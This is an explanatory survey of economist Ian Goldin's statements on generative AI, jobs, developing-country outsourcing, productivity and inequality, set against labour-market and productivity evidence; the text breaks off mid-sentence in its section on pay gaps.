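# Ian Goldin on generative AI, jobs, inequality and global governance since 2023

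## Ian Goldin and his record of comment on AI

Ian Goldin is a South African development economist and Professor of Globalisation and Development at the University of Oxford. Most of his work concerns trade, poverty, migration and international institutions. Since 2023 he has also commented on generative AI. He thinks it could speed up medicine, energy research and innovation, but could also destroy jobs, widen inequality and close off the factory and routine office work through which poor countries have usually grown richer. He wants governments to regulate it.

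Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other media on request. Developers train them on huge archives of human-made material to generate new material that follows the same patterns. The results can be fluent but false. AI research goes back to the 1950s, but most people first encountered generative AI through ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine, according to the economist Daniel Susskind's Gresham College lecture *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gemini, Claude and Grok soon followed.

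### Career

Goldin studied in Cape Town, London and Oxford, and for a time could not return to apartheid South Africa. He ran programmes on trade and the environment at the OECD in Paris and was principal economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Ian Goldin*, from 1996 to 2001 he headed the Development Bank of Southern Africa, which finances infrastructure in the region, and advised President Nelson Mandela.

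In that job he dealt with the World Bank from the borrower's side. In The Web of Us' *How to navigate an entangled future, with Ian Goldin*, a podcast interview from May 2025, he recalled finding the Bank out of date and "very arrogant", with loan terms that South Africa could not accept. He roughly recalled that the government took about 15 million of the 2 billion on offer. He told the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, that it had to change, and Wolfensohn hired him. Goldin was its director of development policy from 2001 to 2003 and a vice president from 2003 to 2006. He left after Paul Wolfowitz, who came from the Bush administration's defence department, succeeded Wolfensohn, and he still considers it a great weakness that the US president picks the Bank's head. So his low opinion of global governance, which he set out in *Divided Nations* (2013) and *The Butterfly Defect* (2014),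 did not come from his views on AI.

In September 2006 Goldin became founding director of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute that James Martin, a writer on information technology, had endowed with $100 million. Over ten years the school set up 45 research programmes with more than 500 academics. Applicants had to show that their problem mattered globally and that their work could lead to solutions as well as journal articles. Goldin had spent his career until then among economists, and he credits the school with teaching him about demography, climate, medicine and AI, and with changing how he thought about some economic questions.

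After stepping down in 2016, he raised money for three programmes in his own field. One studies the future of work, including AI's effect on jobs. Another, on technological and economic change, examines why new technology has not produced faster growth and why income inequality has risen alongside it. The largest, which he finds the hardest intellectually, is on the future of development. He told The Web of Us that its "basic exam question" is where the 25 million people who join Africa's labour market each year will find a living.

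Ian Goldin's website calls him the director of all three programmes. In 2023 the school gave that title to the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey for the programme on work and to the economist Pantelis Koutroumpis for the programme on technological change. Its profile of Goldin says only that he is "responsible for" the programmes. A paper from one of these programmes therefore does not necessarily reflect Goldin's views.

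### Before ChatGPT

Goldin's general account of technology dates from *Age of Discovery* (2016), which he wrote with the political scientist Chris Kutarna. The book compares the present to the Renaissance, when new technology such as the printing press brought both discovery and upheaval. The first edition's subtitle mentioned the "risks and rewards" of a new Renaissance, which the revised edition of 2017 replaced with "storms". Goldin's website lists a 2017 *Irish Times* piece titled "Why Donald Trump is a second Savonarola", a reference to the friar who led a popular movement against the elite of Florence in the 1490s.

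The comparison supports one useful point, that gains and disorder can come from the same source and a society cannot choose only the gains. It is much less helpful for understanding AI in particular, because it doesn't indicate how many jobs are at stake or how soon. Printing displaced scribes, a small trade, whereas the worry about AI is that it could do a large part of all office work. One could also have drawn the same parallel for steam power or the internet.

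Other items from these years deal with automation more directly. Goldin gave an interview in 2017 on how robots would change work and politics, and in February 2018 the *Financial Times* published "Five reasons why universal basic income is a bad idea", a rejection of the flat payment to everyone that some people propose as an answer to automation. In 2019 he presented a BBC radio programme, *Will AI Kill Development?*

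His most specific claim is older than all of these. *IdeasLab 2014* (2014), a video page on Goldin's website, quotes him saying "47% of future jobs will be taken by machines". He added that machines "can't do wisdom, sensitivity or tenderness", and called for good "cyber governance".

### Where the 47% came from

The number comes from a working paper that a programme at Goldin's school had published six months earlier. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and assigns a probability to each new case. They put telemarketers at 99% and writers at about 4%. They counted any occupation above 70% as high risk, and these occupations made up about 47% of US employment.

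Goldin's sentence differs from this in both scope and certainty. Frey and Osborne measured American jobs that existed at the time, while he spoke of "future jobs" without naming a country. Future jobs include occupations that nobody has yet invented, which the estimate could not cover. More seriously, he said "will be taken" rather than "at risk". A high score meant that an occupation looked susceptible to computerisation. The 47% figure does not measure whether employers would find it worth the money to replace anyone, or what new work might appear in the meantime.

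His exception for wisdom and tenderness is closer to the paper. Frey and Osborne named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation of objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Tenderness would fall under social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne revisited the forecast in 2023 and concluded that generative AI had widened the scope of automation, mainly for tasks that people can do remotely, but that the bottlenecks remained. Meyer (2023) reported in *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'* that they declined to issue a new headline figure. The title quotes Frey, who said this was because the systems still needed a human in the loop.

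That judgement is now three years old. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argue that all three bottlenecks have since narrowed. Writing, editing and programming, much of which was rated fairly safe in the 2013 estimates, are now among the work most open to AI. Even the tenderness exception looks weaker. They cite an experiment in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56%. Doing well on such tests is not the same as caring for someone, though employers may consider it enough for some jobs.

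Broady and colleagues also checked the old risk scores against what happened to employment between 2019 and 2024, in 70 occupations:

| Risk of automation, as estimated by Frey and Osborne | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to under 70%) | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | +8% | +22% |

Low-risk jobs did better, as the forecast implied, but the losses were far smaller than half of all work. Because the averages give every occupation the same weight, a single occupation can change them substantially. The high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, the group would have shrunk by about 6%, the same as the moderate-risk group. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%. The 70 occupations are also not a cross-section of the economy, since they come from lists of the jobs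 most and least suited to AI assistance, and the period includes the pandemic.

Data that end in 2024 also miss most of the recent progress in AI. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on payroll records showing that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to other workers. The gap had persisted as the researchers added new data, although some economists attribute it to interest rates or earlier overhiring.

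### Statements on AI, 2023 to 2026

The earliest item about AI on Ian Goldin's website after ChatGPT's release is a piece in the Brazilian outlet E-Investidor from 21 August 2023. Its headline, in English, is "AI is not bringing productivity and income".

Two weeks later, on 5 September, the American bank Citi published *Unleashing AI* (2023) in its Citi GPS series, with Goldin and Koutroumpis among the authors. Citi's summary calls generative AI "a game changer" with tremendous potential to raise productivity. The summary and the Brazilian headline, which seem to conflict, are compatible if the headline describes the present and the report describes what might come. Goldin had long been interested in the gap between present results and future potential. With Koutroumpis and two other colleagues, he wrote "Why is productivity slowing down?" for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. The article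 first appeared in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and was printed in March 2024.

Goldin summed up his position when the Oxford Martin School (2023) announced the Citi report on 25 September, calling generative AI a "dual edged sword". He said it could bring new health cures, energy and innovation, but could also destroy jobs, undermine democracy and widen divisions within societies and between countries. He said the task now was to develop "the regulatory frameworks and guardrails" that would spread the benefits widely and make them last.

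This statement is more careful than the one from 2014, because Goldin said that the technology "could" destroy jobs, not that machines "will" take them, and he dropped the percentage. It is also harder to test, since he attached no numbers or dates to any of the dangers. He did not specify what the guardrails should be, or whether national governments or an international body should build them.

No title from 2024 on his site mentions AI. He returned to the subject in May 2025, on The Web of Us, while describing his research programmes. He said AI was removing the middle rungs of the development ladder, the repetitive, rules-based jobs through which countries have historically grown richer. He again predicted without qualification that there would be "no call centers in the future", and no production lines of the kind that once employed people in Europe, the United States and Asia. He was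 more hopeful about learning. Researchers need ever longer to master a field, and he hoped that Gemini and ChatGPT would help.

Goldin said little about AI in the rest of that interview. When the host asked what gave him hope, he named advances in medicine and nearly free clean energy, and did not credit AI with either. He also called for new coalitions of businesses, cities and willing countries, after describing the dangers of protectionism, nationalism and climate change. He mentioned technology there only as something that would make more people feel left behind.

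Two later items have AI in the title: "Facing the Future: Globalisation, AI & Migration", a Central Asian University podcast of 11 August 2025, and "AI and the Future of Jobs and Society", in the *Business Herald* on 24 March 2026. The latest entry on Goldin's website, dated 17 July 2026, is a *South China Morning Post* piece in which he urges market diversity.

Goldin's comments on AI make up a small part of his public work. His media page has about 70 entries between February 2023 and July 2026, and three of them name AI in the title. On his website's podcast page, one of the 21 episodes from April 2023 to January 2026 does. Counting titles misses some of his comments, since the Web of Us episode doesn't name AI in its title but contains his clearest remarks on AI and poor countries. He has written no book on AI and, unless the *Business Herald* piece is one, no column devoted to it.

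Goldin's record of comment on AI consists of a number of interviews and one report for a bank. He wrote the report with several other people, so its figures cannot be attributed to him alone. In the interviews he speaks briefly and seldom gives sources for his claims, and the 47% estimate shows how a figure can be distorted in that setting.

Goldin wrote mostly about other subjects in these years. He published *Age of the City* with Tom Lee-Devlin in 2023 and *The Shortest History of Migration* in 2024, and broadcasters and newspapers asked him about Donald Trump's tariffs through much of 2025.

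## AI and jobs in poorer countries

Goldin's most distinctive claim about AI, that it will deprive poor countries of the work through which others became rich, is older than ChatGPT. Goldin presented *Will AI Kill Development?* on BBC radio on 7 April 2019, and later that month the BBC published his article on the same theme, *Will AI kill developing world growth?*

### The development ladder

Poor countries have cheap labour, so foreign companies send them simple, repetitive work. For decades this was factory work, and more recently it has also included call-centre and back-office work. People leave farming for these jobs, earn more, and learn skills they later take to other employers. Over time the country moves to harder and better-paid work. Goldin's examples were China, Thailand and Vietnam. *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the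 example of South Korea, which went from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry and then electronics. South Korea's GDP per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020.

Goldin worries that machines will do repetitive work more cheaply. Companies would then have little reason to move production to low-wage countries, and may bring back what they moved earlier. Countries that have not yet industrialised would lose access to the middle stages of economic development.

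Machines have to be very cheap to bring work back from poorer countries. The AI Frontiers commentary compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. A machine that does the same work for $50 a day undercuts the American, but to bring the sewing back from Bangladesh it would have to cost less than $3 a day plus the cost of shipping and delay. Software that answers calls or processes invoices costs very little for each extra task, so it can become cheap enough much sooner than a sewing robot can.

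In 2019 Goldin wrote that AI was already removing back-office jobs of the kind that companies had moved to India, Vietnam, South Africa and Morocco. He also wrote that robots had replaced well over half of the jobs in the car and related industries of rich countries, and that automated systems were getting better satisfaction ratings than people in call centres. He expected the new jobs to appear mainly in parts of the rich world and skilled people from poor countries to follow them, because AI specialists tend to prefer safe, developed cities, though he allowed for exceptions such as Bangalore. The title of *Facing the Future*, his August 2025 podcast for Central Asian University, also mentions both AI and migration.

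Economists use the term "premature deindustrialisation" for the loss of factory jobs in a country that is not yet rich. The education website tutor2u used the term when it summarised Goldin's case in *Will AI kill developing world growth?* (2019). Goldin's article describes the mechanism without naming it. The trend is about two decades old, so AI cannot have started it, though AI could make it worse.

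### 25 million new workers a year

On The Web of Us in May 2025, Goldin said that technology, tariffs and climate change make it hard to see how the 25 million people who join Africa's labour market each year will earn a living.

At that rate, 250 million people would arrive in a decade, far more than outsourcing employs. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), by the industry's trade association, IBPAP, puts the Philippine workforce in outsourced office and IT services at 1.89 million in 2025, including 1.68 million in contact centres and business processes. IBPAP also says that the country has 17% of the industry's workers worldwide, which implies a global total of about 11 million, including India, which has the largest industry, and all of Africa.

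If AI eliminated all 11 million jobs, the loss would equal the number of people who enter Africa's labour market in a little over five months, and many of the lost jobs would be in India and the Philippines. Even without AI, call centres could not have employed most of these Africans. The Philippine industry, one of the great successes of outsourcing, added about 80,000 jobs a year between 2016 and 2025. Africa would need some 300 industries growing at that pace to employ them all. Kenya hopes to bring in a million outsourcing jobs over five years, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, but by Goldin's figure 125 million Africans would start looking for work in that time.

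His claim therefore has to rest on how much the jobs that AI destroys directly contribute to the rest of the economy, through export earnings, local spending and the spread of skills, rather than on how many of them there are. Some evidence suggests that this contribution is large. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that IT, professional services and finance supplied only 2% of jobs in Kenya but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. But many of these firms serve Kenyans, so exports account for only part of that growth.

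Goldin gave no source for the 25 million. The World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative* (2026), an announcement of a conference talk, predicts an "unprecedented surge" in the working-age population of sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East over the next 25 years, but gives no annual figure for Africa. The number is best treated as Goldin's own. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since even half as many people each year would add up to 125 million in a decade, about 11 times the world's outsourcing workforce.

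### Which countries are most exposed

In 2019 Goldin wrote that AI threatened about 40% of jobs in Europe, almost half in the United States and an even greater share in developing countries. Estimates for generative AI show the opposite pattern, with a larger share of jobs exposed in richer countries. In 2025 the UN's International Labour Organization published an index that scores occupations by how much of their work generative AI could automate. UN News (2025) reported that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were in exposed occupations, against 11% in low-income countries. Exposure doesn't mean that a job will disappear. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary of the index, Párraga Pérez (2025) notes that about 25% of workers worldwide have some exposure but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category.

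According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in rich ones.

These figures count against Goldin's 2019 ranking but are weaker evidence against the ladder argument. Such an index covers the jobs people have now. A country where most people farm or keep small shops has few office jobs to lose, but Goldin is concerned with the jobs it would have gained next. The ILO index also relies on Polish data about what each occupation involves, and a clerk in Malawi may do different tasks from one in Poland.

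Generative AI also affects more than the routine jobs that Goldin emphasises. The Oxford Martin School's *AI and the future of work in developing countries* (2025) announced a talk by Pablo Egaña-delSol, a visiting fellow on the future of work programme that Goldin set up. Egaña-delSol argued that AI in developing countries increasingly affects educated workers, younger adults and women in certain roles, while earlier automation mainly affected routine or low-skilled jobs. If he is right, higher-skilled jobs are at risk too, and the outlook is in one respect worse than the one Goldin describes.

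Companies in poor countries have been slow to adopt AI, and this has protected some workers. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. A study of online job postings in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025, cited by the World Bank, found strong displacement in high-income countries and a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect elsewhere. Slow adoption offers less protection to workers who serve foreign customers, because an American bank that installs a voice agent can eliminate a job in Manila.

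### Outsourcing since ChatGPT

Exporting firms are therefore the best place to look for the effect that Goldin predicts. The Philippine industry has kept growing, though more slowly:

| Year | Workers (millions) | Revenue (US$ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 | 32.5 |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 35.5 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 38.0 |
| 2025 | 1.89 | 40.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 42.3 |
| 2028 (original target) | 2.5 | 59 |
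| 2028 (revised in July 2026) | 1.85 to 2.14 | 43.3 to 50.5 |

Goldin wrote in 2019 that automated systems were already getting better satisfaction ratings than people in call centres. Evidently that wasn't enough to make companies replace their staff, as employment in the industry rose by about 45% between 2019 and 2025. Newsbytes.PH reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026) that contact centres and business processes alone added more than 60,000 jobs in 2025. But annual job growth fell from about 8% in 2023 to about 4% in 2025, and in the industry's worst case the workforce would be slightly smaller in 2028 than in 2025 while revenue would be 7% higher. The trade publication Nearshore Americas called this "growth without jobs" in *The Philippine Paradox*, but that describes the worst case better than it describes 2025, when the industry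 was still adding jobs.

AI is only one reason for the lower targets. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reported that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, also blamed geopolitical uncertainty and rival outsourcing centres. He said that AI was not yet used at scale, and that companies had found other work for the entry-level staff affected by AI trials. A trade association has reason to reassure clients and recruits, so its account of redeployment calls for some caution. Two of the six rivals Madrid named, South Africa and Egypt, are in Africa, where Goldin thinks this route is closing.

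*Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study, drew on interviews with workers, officials and 40 firms that export digital services from the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The firms described job displacement from AI as modest, but it fell mainly on junior and lower-skilled workers. According to a report quoted in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025), two-thirds of Philippine exporters of digital services were actively using AI and a quarter had seen a change in their mix of jobs.

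The evidence from South Asia is more worrying. The World Bank found that generative AI had cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations most exposed to it and easiest to replace. Across all the firms studied, listings fell by only 1.6%, but they fell more at firms with international ties. This pattern is consistent with foreign clients automating work they used to send abroad. Fewer listings mean slower hiring, but they don't by themselves show that employment has shrunk. The AI Frontiers commentary forecasts that outsourcing in India will lose perhaps half a million jobs over three years.

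Goldin's forecast that call centres will disappear has not come true, though he gave no date for it. The slowdown in hiring fits a milder version of his claim, in which the industry survives but no longer gives many people their first job. Losing those jobs would still matter in countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have built up service exports and have many educated young people without work.

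### Factories

Much less of this evidence concerns production lines, which Goldin also expects to disappear. Generative AI mostly does on-screen work. The World Bank puts Ethiopia and Viet Nam among the countries whose workers are least exposed, because so many work in farming or manufacturing, and it expects only modest effects on their employment. The AI Frontiers commentary expresses the same fears as Goldin but acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence about AI and manufacturing.

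Demand for AI has also created factory work. Goods used to build AI systems, such as chips and electronics, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand exported the most among developing countries, so the gains have gone largely to countries that had already industrialised, with little benefit for those that have no electronics industry.

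Better robots could change this. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, AI reaches about 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. If AI can also do routine manual work, the share passes 50%, including many jobs in factories and farming. Goldin's prediction about production lines depends on that second scenario. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has published a similar view, that manufacturing no longer works as a general path out of poverty, though Vietnam, Bangladesh and parts of East Africa may benefit from it for another generation. It adds that people may still do most garment-making for a while because fabric is hard for machines to handle.

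### The case for more outsourcing

The trade economist Richard Baldwin expects AI to send more service work to poor countries. In a talk that IMA India summarised, he argued that language models give workers anywhere the skills and writing style of well-paid professionals in rich countries. If a task still needs a person to guide the AI and check its work, an employer can save money by hiring that person in Nairobi instead of New York. Speech translation would open the market to countries where few people speak English, although India and the Philippines would lose some of their advantage. Baldwin expects incomes in poor and rich countries to move closer together as a result.

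His own research supports part of this. Freelancers from a rich and a poorer country did the same tasks with and without ChatGPT, and the gap in the quality of their work narrowed considerably when both groups had it. The World Bank also cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the output of customer support workers by 15%. Such results changed some economists' expectations. In *Technology’s Bifurcated Bite*, Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri (2023) noted that earlier researchers had expected AI to replace unskilled labour and widen the gap between countries, but thought generative AI made this less certain because the least skilled seemed to gain most from it.

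In Kenya, however, an AI mentor for small businesses improved results at firms already doing well but worsened them at weaker ones, whose owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their businesses.

Baldwin and Goldin disagree mainly over whether the work will still need a person. If it does, cheaper labour remains an advantage and AI makes it more valuable. If AI can handle a whole call, companies don't need to hire anyone in either city. The freelancer experiment can't settle this, since the gap between two workers also narrows when AI does most of the work for both. Recent progress in AI favours Goldin's view. The online summary of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes AI as now "autonomously executing complex tasks". Studies so far disagree on whether AI increases offshoring, reduces it or has no measurable effect.

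### Teaching, medicine and what Goldin concedes

Goldin accepted in 2019 that AI might help poor countries in other ways. He acknowledged the hope that it could make up for missing infrastructure, as mobile phones had done, and bring education and work to remote areas. tutor2u's summary of his case also mentions cheap basic medical care for millions. Goldin's examples were two Kenyan services: M-Pesa, which more than 60% of Kenyans used to send money by phone, and M-Tiba, which provided health services to more than four million people. But he thought it too early to say whether such companies would succeed or other countries could copy them.

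The evidence is better now. The World Bank describes Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message and costs about $5 per student. A randomised trial in Ghana found that it raised scores by roughly a year of learning. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women who used PROMPTS, a messaging service for new and expectant mothers, learned more and sought care more often. M-Pesa has since begun to use AI to judge whether people without a bank account can repay a loan. Medical evidence is still thin, because only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

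These are real gains where teachers and doctors are scarce, and they weigh against Goldin's more pessimistic statements. But they don't replace the lost jobs, at least not quickly, because a child who learns more mathematics will still need work.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

Goldin also expects AI to widen inequality between countries, and the World Bank largely agrees. It considers this highly probable, and in its most likely scenario the gap in AI use between high-income countries and the rest grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. The new jobs are going mainly to rich countries, as Goldin predicted in 2019. In the first half of 2025, employers in rich countries asked for AI skills in job advertisements more than five times as often as employers in middle-income countries did.

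In the Bank's most optimistic projection for the 2020s, AI would raise potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Poorer economies would still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9, so they would take much longer to catch up.

In the Bank's projections, poor countries fall behind because they use too little AI, whereas Goldin thinks AI used elsewhere will take away their work. Electricity, internet access and training are a fairly clear remedy for the first problem, but they would do much less for a country whose foreign customers no longer need its workers.

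## AI, productivity and inequality in rich economies

Goldin and Koutroumpis helped write a report for Citi in September 2023. According to the Oxford Martin School, the report found that generative AI could displace more jobs and increase inequality more than earlier waves of technology, and do so faster. Goldin did not make this comparison in his own "dual edged sword" statement.

The report also says inequality could grow even if nobody loses a job. Large language models are expensive to operate, so people and companies that can afford them may gain an advantage over those that can't. But Citi GPS expected open-source developers to drive much of the innovation in models, which should lower prices, and thought generative AI might bring AI "to the masses". It didn't say which effect would be stronger.

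Koutroumpis said in a statement that adopting these tools "appears to correlate with a sizeable productivity boost". A tool can help its users long before it affects a whole economy, so this doesn't contradict the E-Investidor headline about AI not bringing productivity and income.

### The productivity puzzle

In July 2025 Goldin appeared on Oxera's *Why is productivity slowing down*, a podcast about why economies grow slowly while technology, with AI as the main example, seems to advance quickly.

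*Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022), a long research review that Citi helped to fund, is his most thorough treatment of that puzzle. It compares 1996–2005 with 2006–2017 in five rich countries. Annual growth in output per hour fell from 2.6% to 1.0% in the United States, from 2.2% to 0.45% in Britain, and by about half in Germany and Japan. If the earlier trend had continued, American GDP per person would have been $12,610 higher in 2017.

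They began with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour into three parts:

$$\Delta \log y = \Delta \log A + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta \log k + \alpha\,\Delta \log h$$

Here *y* is output per hour, *k* is capital per hour worked, *h* is an index of the workforce's skills, and *α* is labour's share of income. *A* is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as whatever growth the other two terms leave unexplained. It therefore includes better technology, but also better management and errors in the data.

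They then looked for causes that met three tests. A cause had to be large enough to matter when about one percentage point of growth a year was missing, it had to begin before the slowdown did, and it had to operate in many countries. The financial crisis of 2007–08 fails the second test as a complete explanation, because American productivity growth had started to slow around 2005. Their estimates for the United States were:

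| Cause | Contribution to the slowdown (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in capital per worker | 0.70 |
| Smaller gains from business shifting to more productive firms | 0.38 |
| Fewer spillovers from intangible investment, such as software and research | 0.28 |
| Mismeasurement of prices and output | 0.21 |
| Slower growth in trade | 0.13 |
| Changes in workers' skills | −0.01 |
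| All of these together | 1.7 |
| Actual slowdown | 1.61 |

The close match is partly luck. The same causes explain 15% of the American slowdown at the low end of their ranges and 195% at the high end. For Japan, the method accounts for a slowdown of 2.05 points, but the actual slowdown was 0.82. The paper also acknowledges that some of the causes overlap.

The table has no line for technology because Goldin and his colleagues could not quantify its effect. Instead, they weighed the views of two economists, Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson. Gordon thinks digital inventions have changed a narrower part of life than electricity or running water did. Brynjolfsson thinks the gains are real but delayed. One precedent for such a delay is the electric motor, which took about four decades to replace steam and brought large gains only after owners had completely reorganised their factories.

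Goldin and colleagues found such a delay plausible but concluded that the optimists had not yet shown that the gains would come. Earlier technologies of this kind had brought a burst of new companies, and young firms had done well, whereas in recent years fewer firms had opened and large ones had gained ground. The study's data end in 2017, so its conclusion is a reason for caution about AI rather than a finding about generative AI.

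### Can AI destroy jobs without raising productivity?

If AI does work that people used to do and output stays the same, output per hour worked goes up. A prediction that AI will destroy many jobs therefore usually implies higher productivity, which makes Goldin's combination of views look odd.

Goldin's doubts about productivity concern the present, while most of his warnings about jobs concern the future. The two are consistent if companies take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electric motors. But slow adoption delays job losses as well as productivity gains, so it can't explain large job losses now without higher productivity.

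Another possibility is that AI replaces people without saving much money. In *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that early generative AI cut the cost of a range of tasks by about 14.4%. At that rate, a company with 100 equally paid employees and no other costs would reduce its total costs by only 1.4% if AI took over the work of ten of them. Its output per unit of all inputs would hardly change, but its output per hour would rise by 11% because 90 people would produce what 100 did.

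So small savings can explain weak total factor productivity, but not weak output per hour, unless the ten find new jobs in which they produce very little. They can also explain weak output per hour in a country that rents its AI from abroad, because most of the fee then counts as another country's output. Acemoglu also thinks the savings have probably grown as AI has become able to do longer tasks by itself.

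The gains could also go to a few companies. Goldin and his colleagues reviewed a study of 24 rich countries, which found that the most productive 5% of firms in each industry were three to four times as productive as the rest and paid higher wages. The gap widened between 2001 and 2014. If only such firms learn to use AI well, average productivity may rise slowly while their owners' and employees' incomes grow faster than other people's. Most people would see little extra income, as the E-Investidor headline suggests. Job losses would probably be limited too, at least until the leading firms took business from rivals that employ more people.

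None of this can reconcile weak productivity with very large job losses. If AI did 47% of today's work, the share Goldin gave in 2014, and output did not fall, output per hour would rise by almost 90%, and statistical offices could not miss it. But a loss of one or two percent of jobs could easily go unnoticed in the productivity figures.

### Evidence from the United States

American productivity growth has recovered since the slowdown that Goldin and his colleagues studied. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, puts it at an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, about twice the rate for 2006–2017.

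AI may have had little to do with the recovery. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Feng (2026) reported Furman's estimate that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that he saw no "AI miracle" in the figures. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

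Furman divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have not yet adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. This supports the claims that adoption is slow and that the gains go to few firms. But Furman expects the other firms to catch up, and annual growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%. That increase would be roughly as large as the fall in rich countries' productivity growth after 2005.

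In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he also used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imports. The figure was 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices included. These estimates cover the effects of spending and leave out any productivity gains from AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The simulation also implies that the boom has so far lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, though a fall in share prices could reverse much of that.

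The strongest evidence of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimated that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million its 2005–2019 trend would predict. They attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, rather than to layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

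A shortfall of 1.5 million is about 1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Even if AI did all of that work, output per hour would be only about 1% higher, or a little more if these jobs are unusually productive. This is not far from Furman's half a point. At the present scale, Goldin can consistently hold that many people are losing jobs to AI and that it is adding little to productivity.

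But AI probably didn't cause the whole shortfall. The timing test that Goldin and his colleagues applied to the productivity slowdown is useful here too. ChatGPT had been out for only five months in April 2023, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all in 2026. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which the researchers mention, fit the early part of the decline better.

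The figures for entry-level workers are more direct evidence of a link to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for these workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with the payroll records on Americans aged 22 to 25.

Programming is one example of how big gains at a task may not become big gains in output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Yet MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and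 released only 30% more software. The number of new apps rose moderately, and total use of apps did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. People still have to do the parts of the job that AI does not, which limits how much software gets produced. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. Zero would mean that neither could replace the other, so 0.25 means that more AI adds little without more human work.

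This supports Goldin on productivity but not on jobs. If people are the bottleneck, companies have a reason to keep them, and perhaps to hire more. If AI learns to do the remaining steps, both output and job losses could rise quickly. The increase from 40% to 180% across three generations of tools shows how much coding alone has changed.

### Will AI widen pay gaps?

Baldwin expects AI to narrow pay gaps within rich countries, as well as bring more service work to poor ones. In IMD's *AI's new skills twist* (2024), he argues that from 1870 to 1970 machines helped manual workers and inequality fell. Computers then helped people with degrees, and it rose. He thinks AI will help less-skilled workers most, because it reproduces the experience that employers pay senior professionals for. In one of many new "middle jobs", a nurse with a good medical AI could take over some of a doctor's work and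 earn more.

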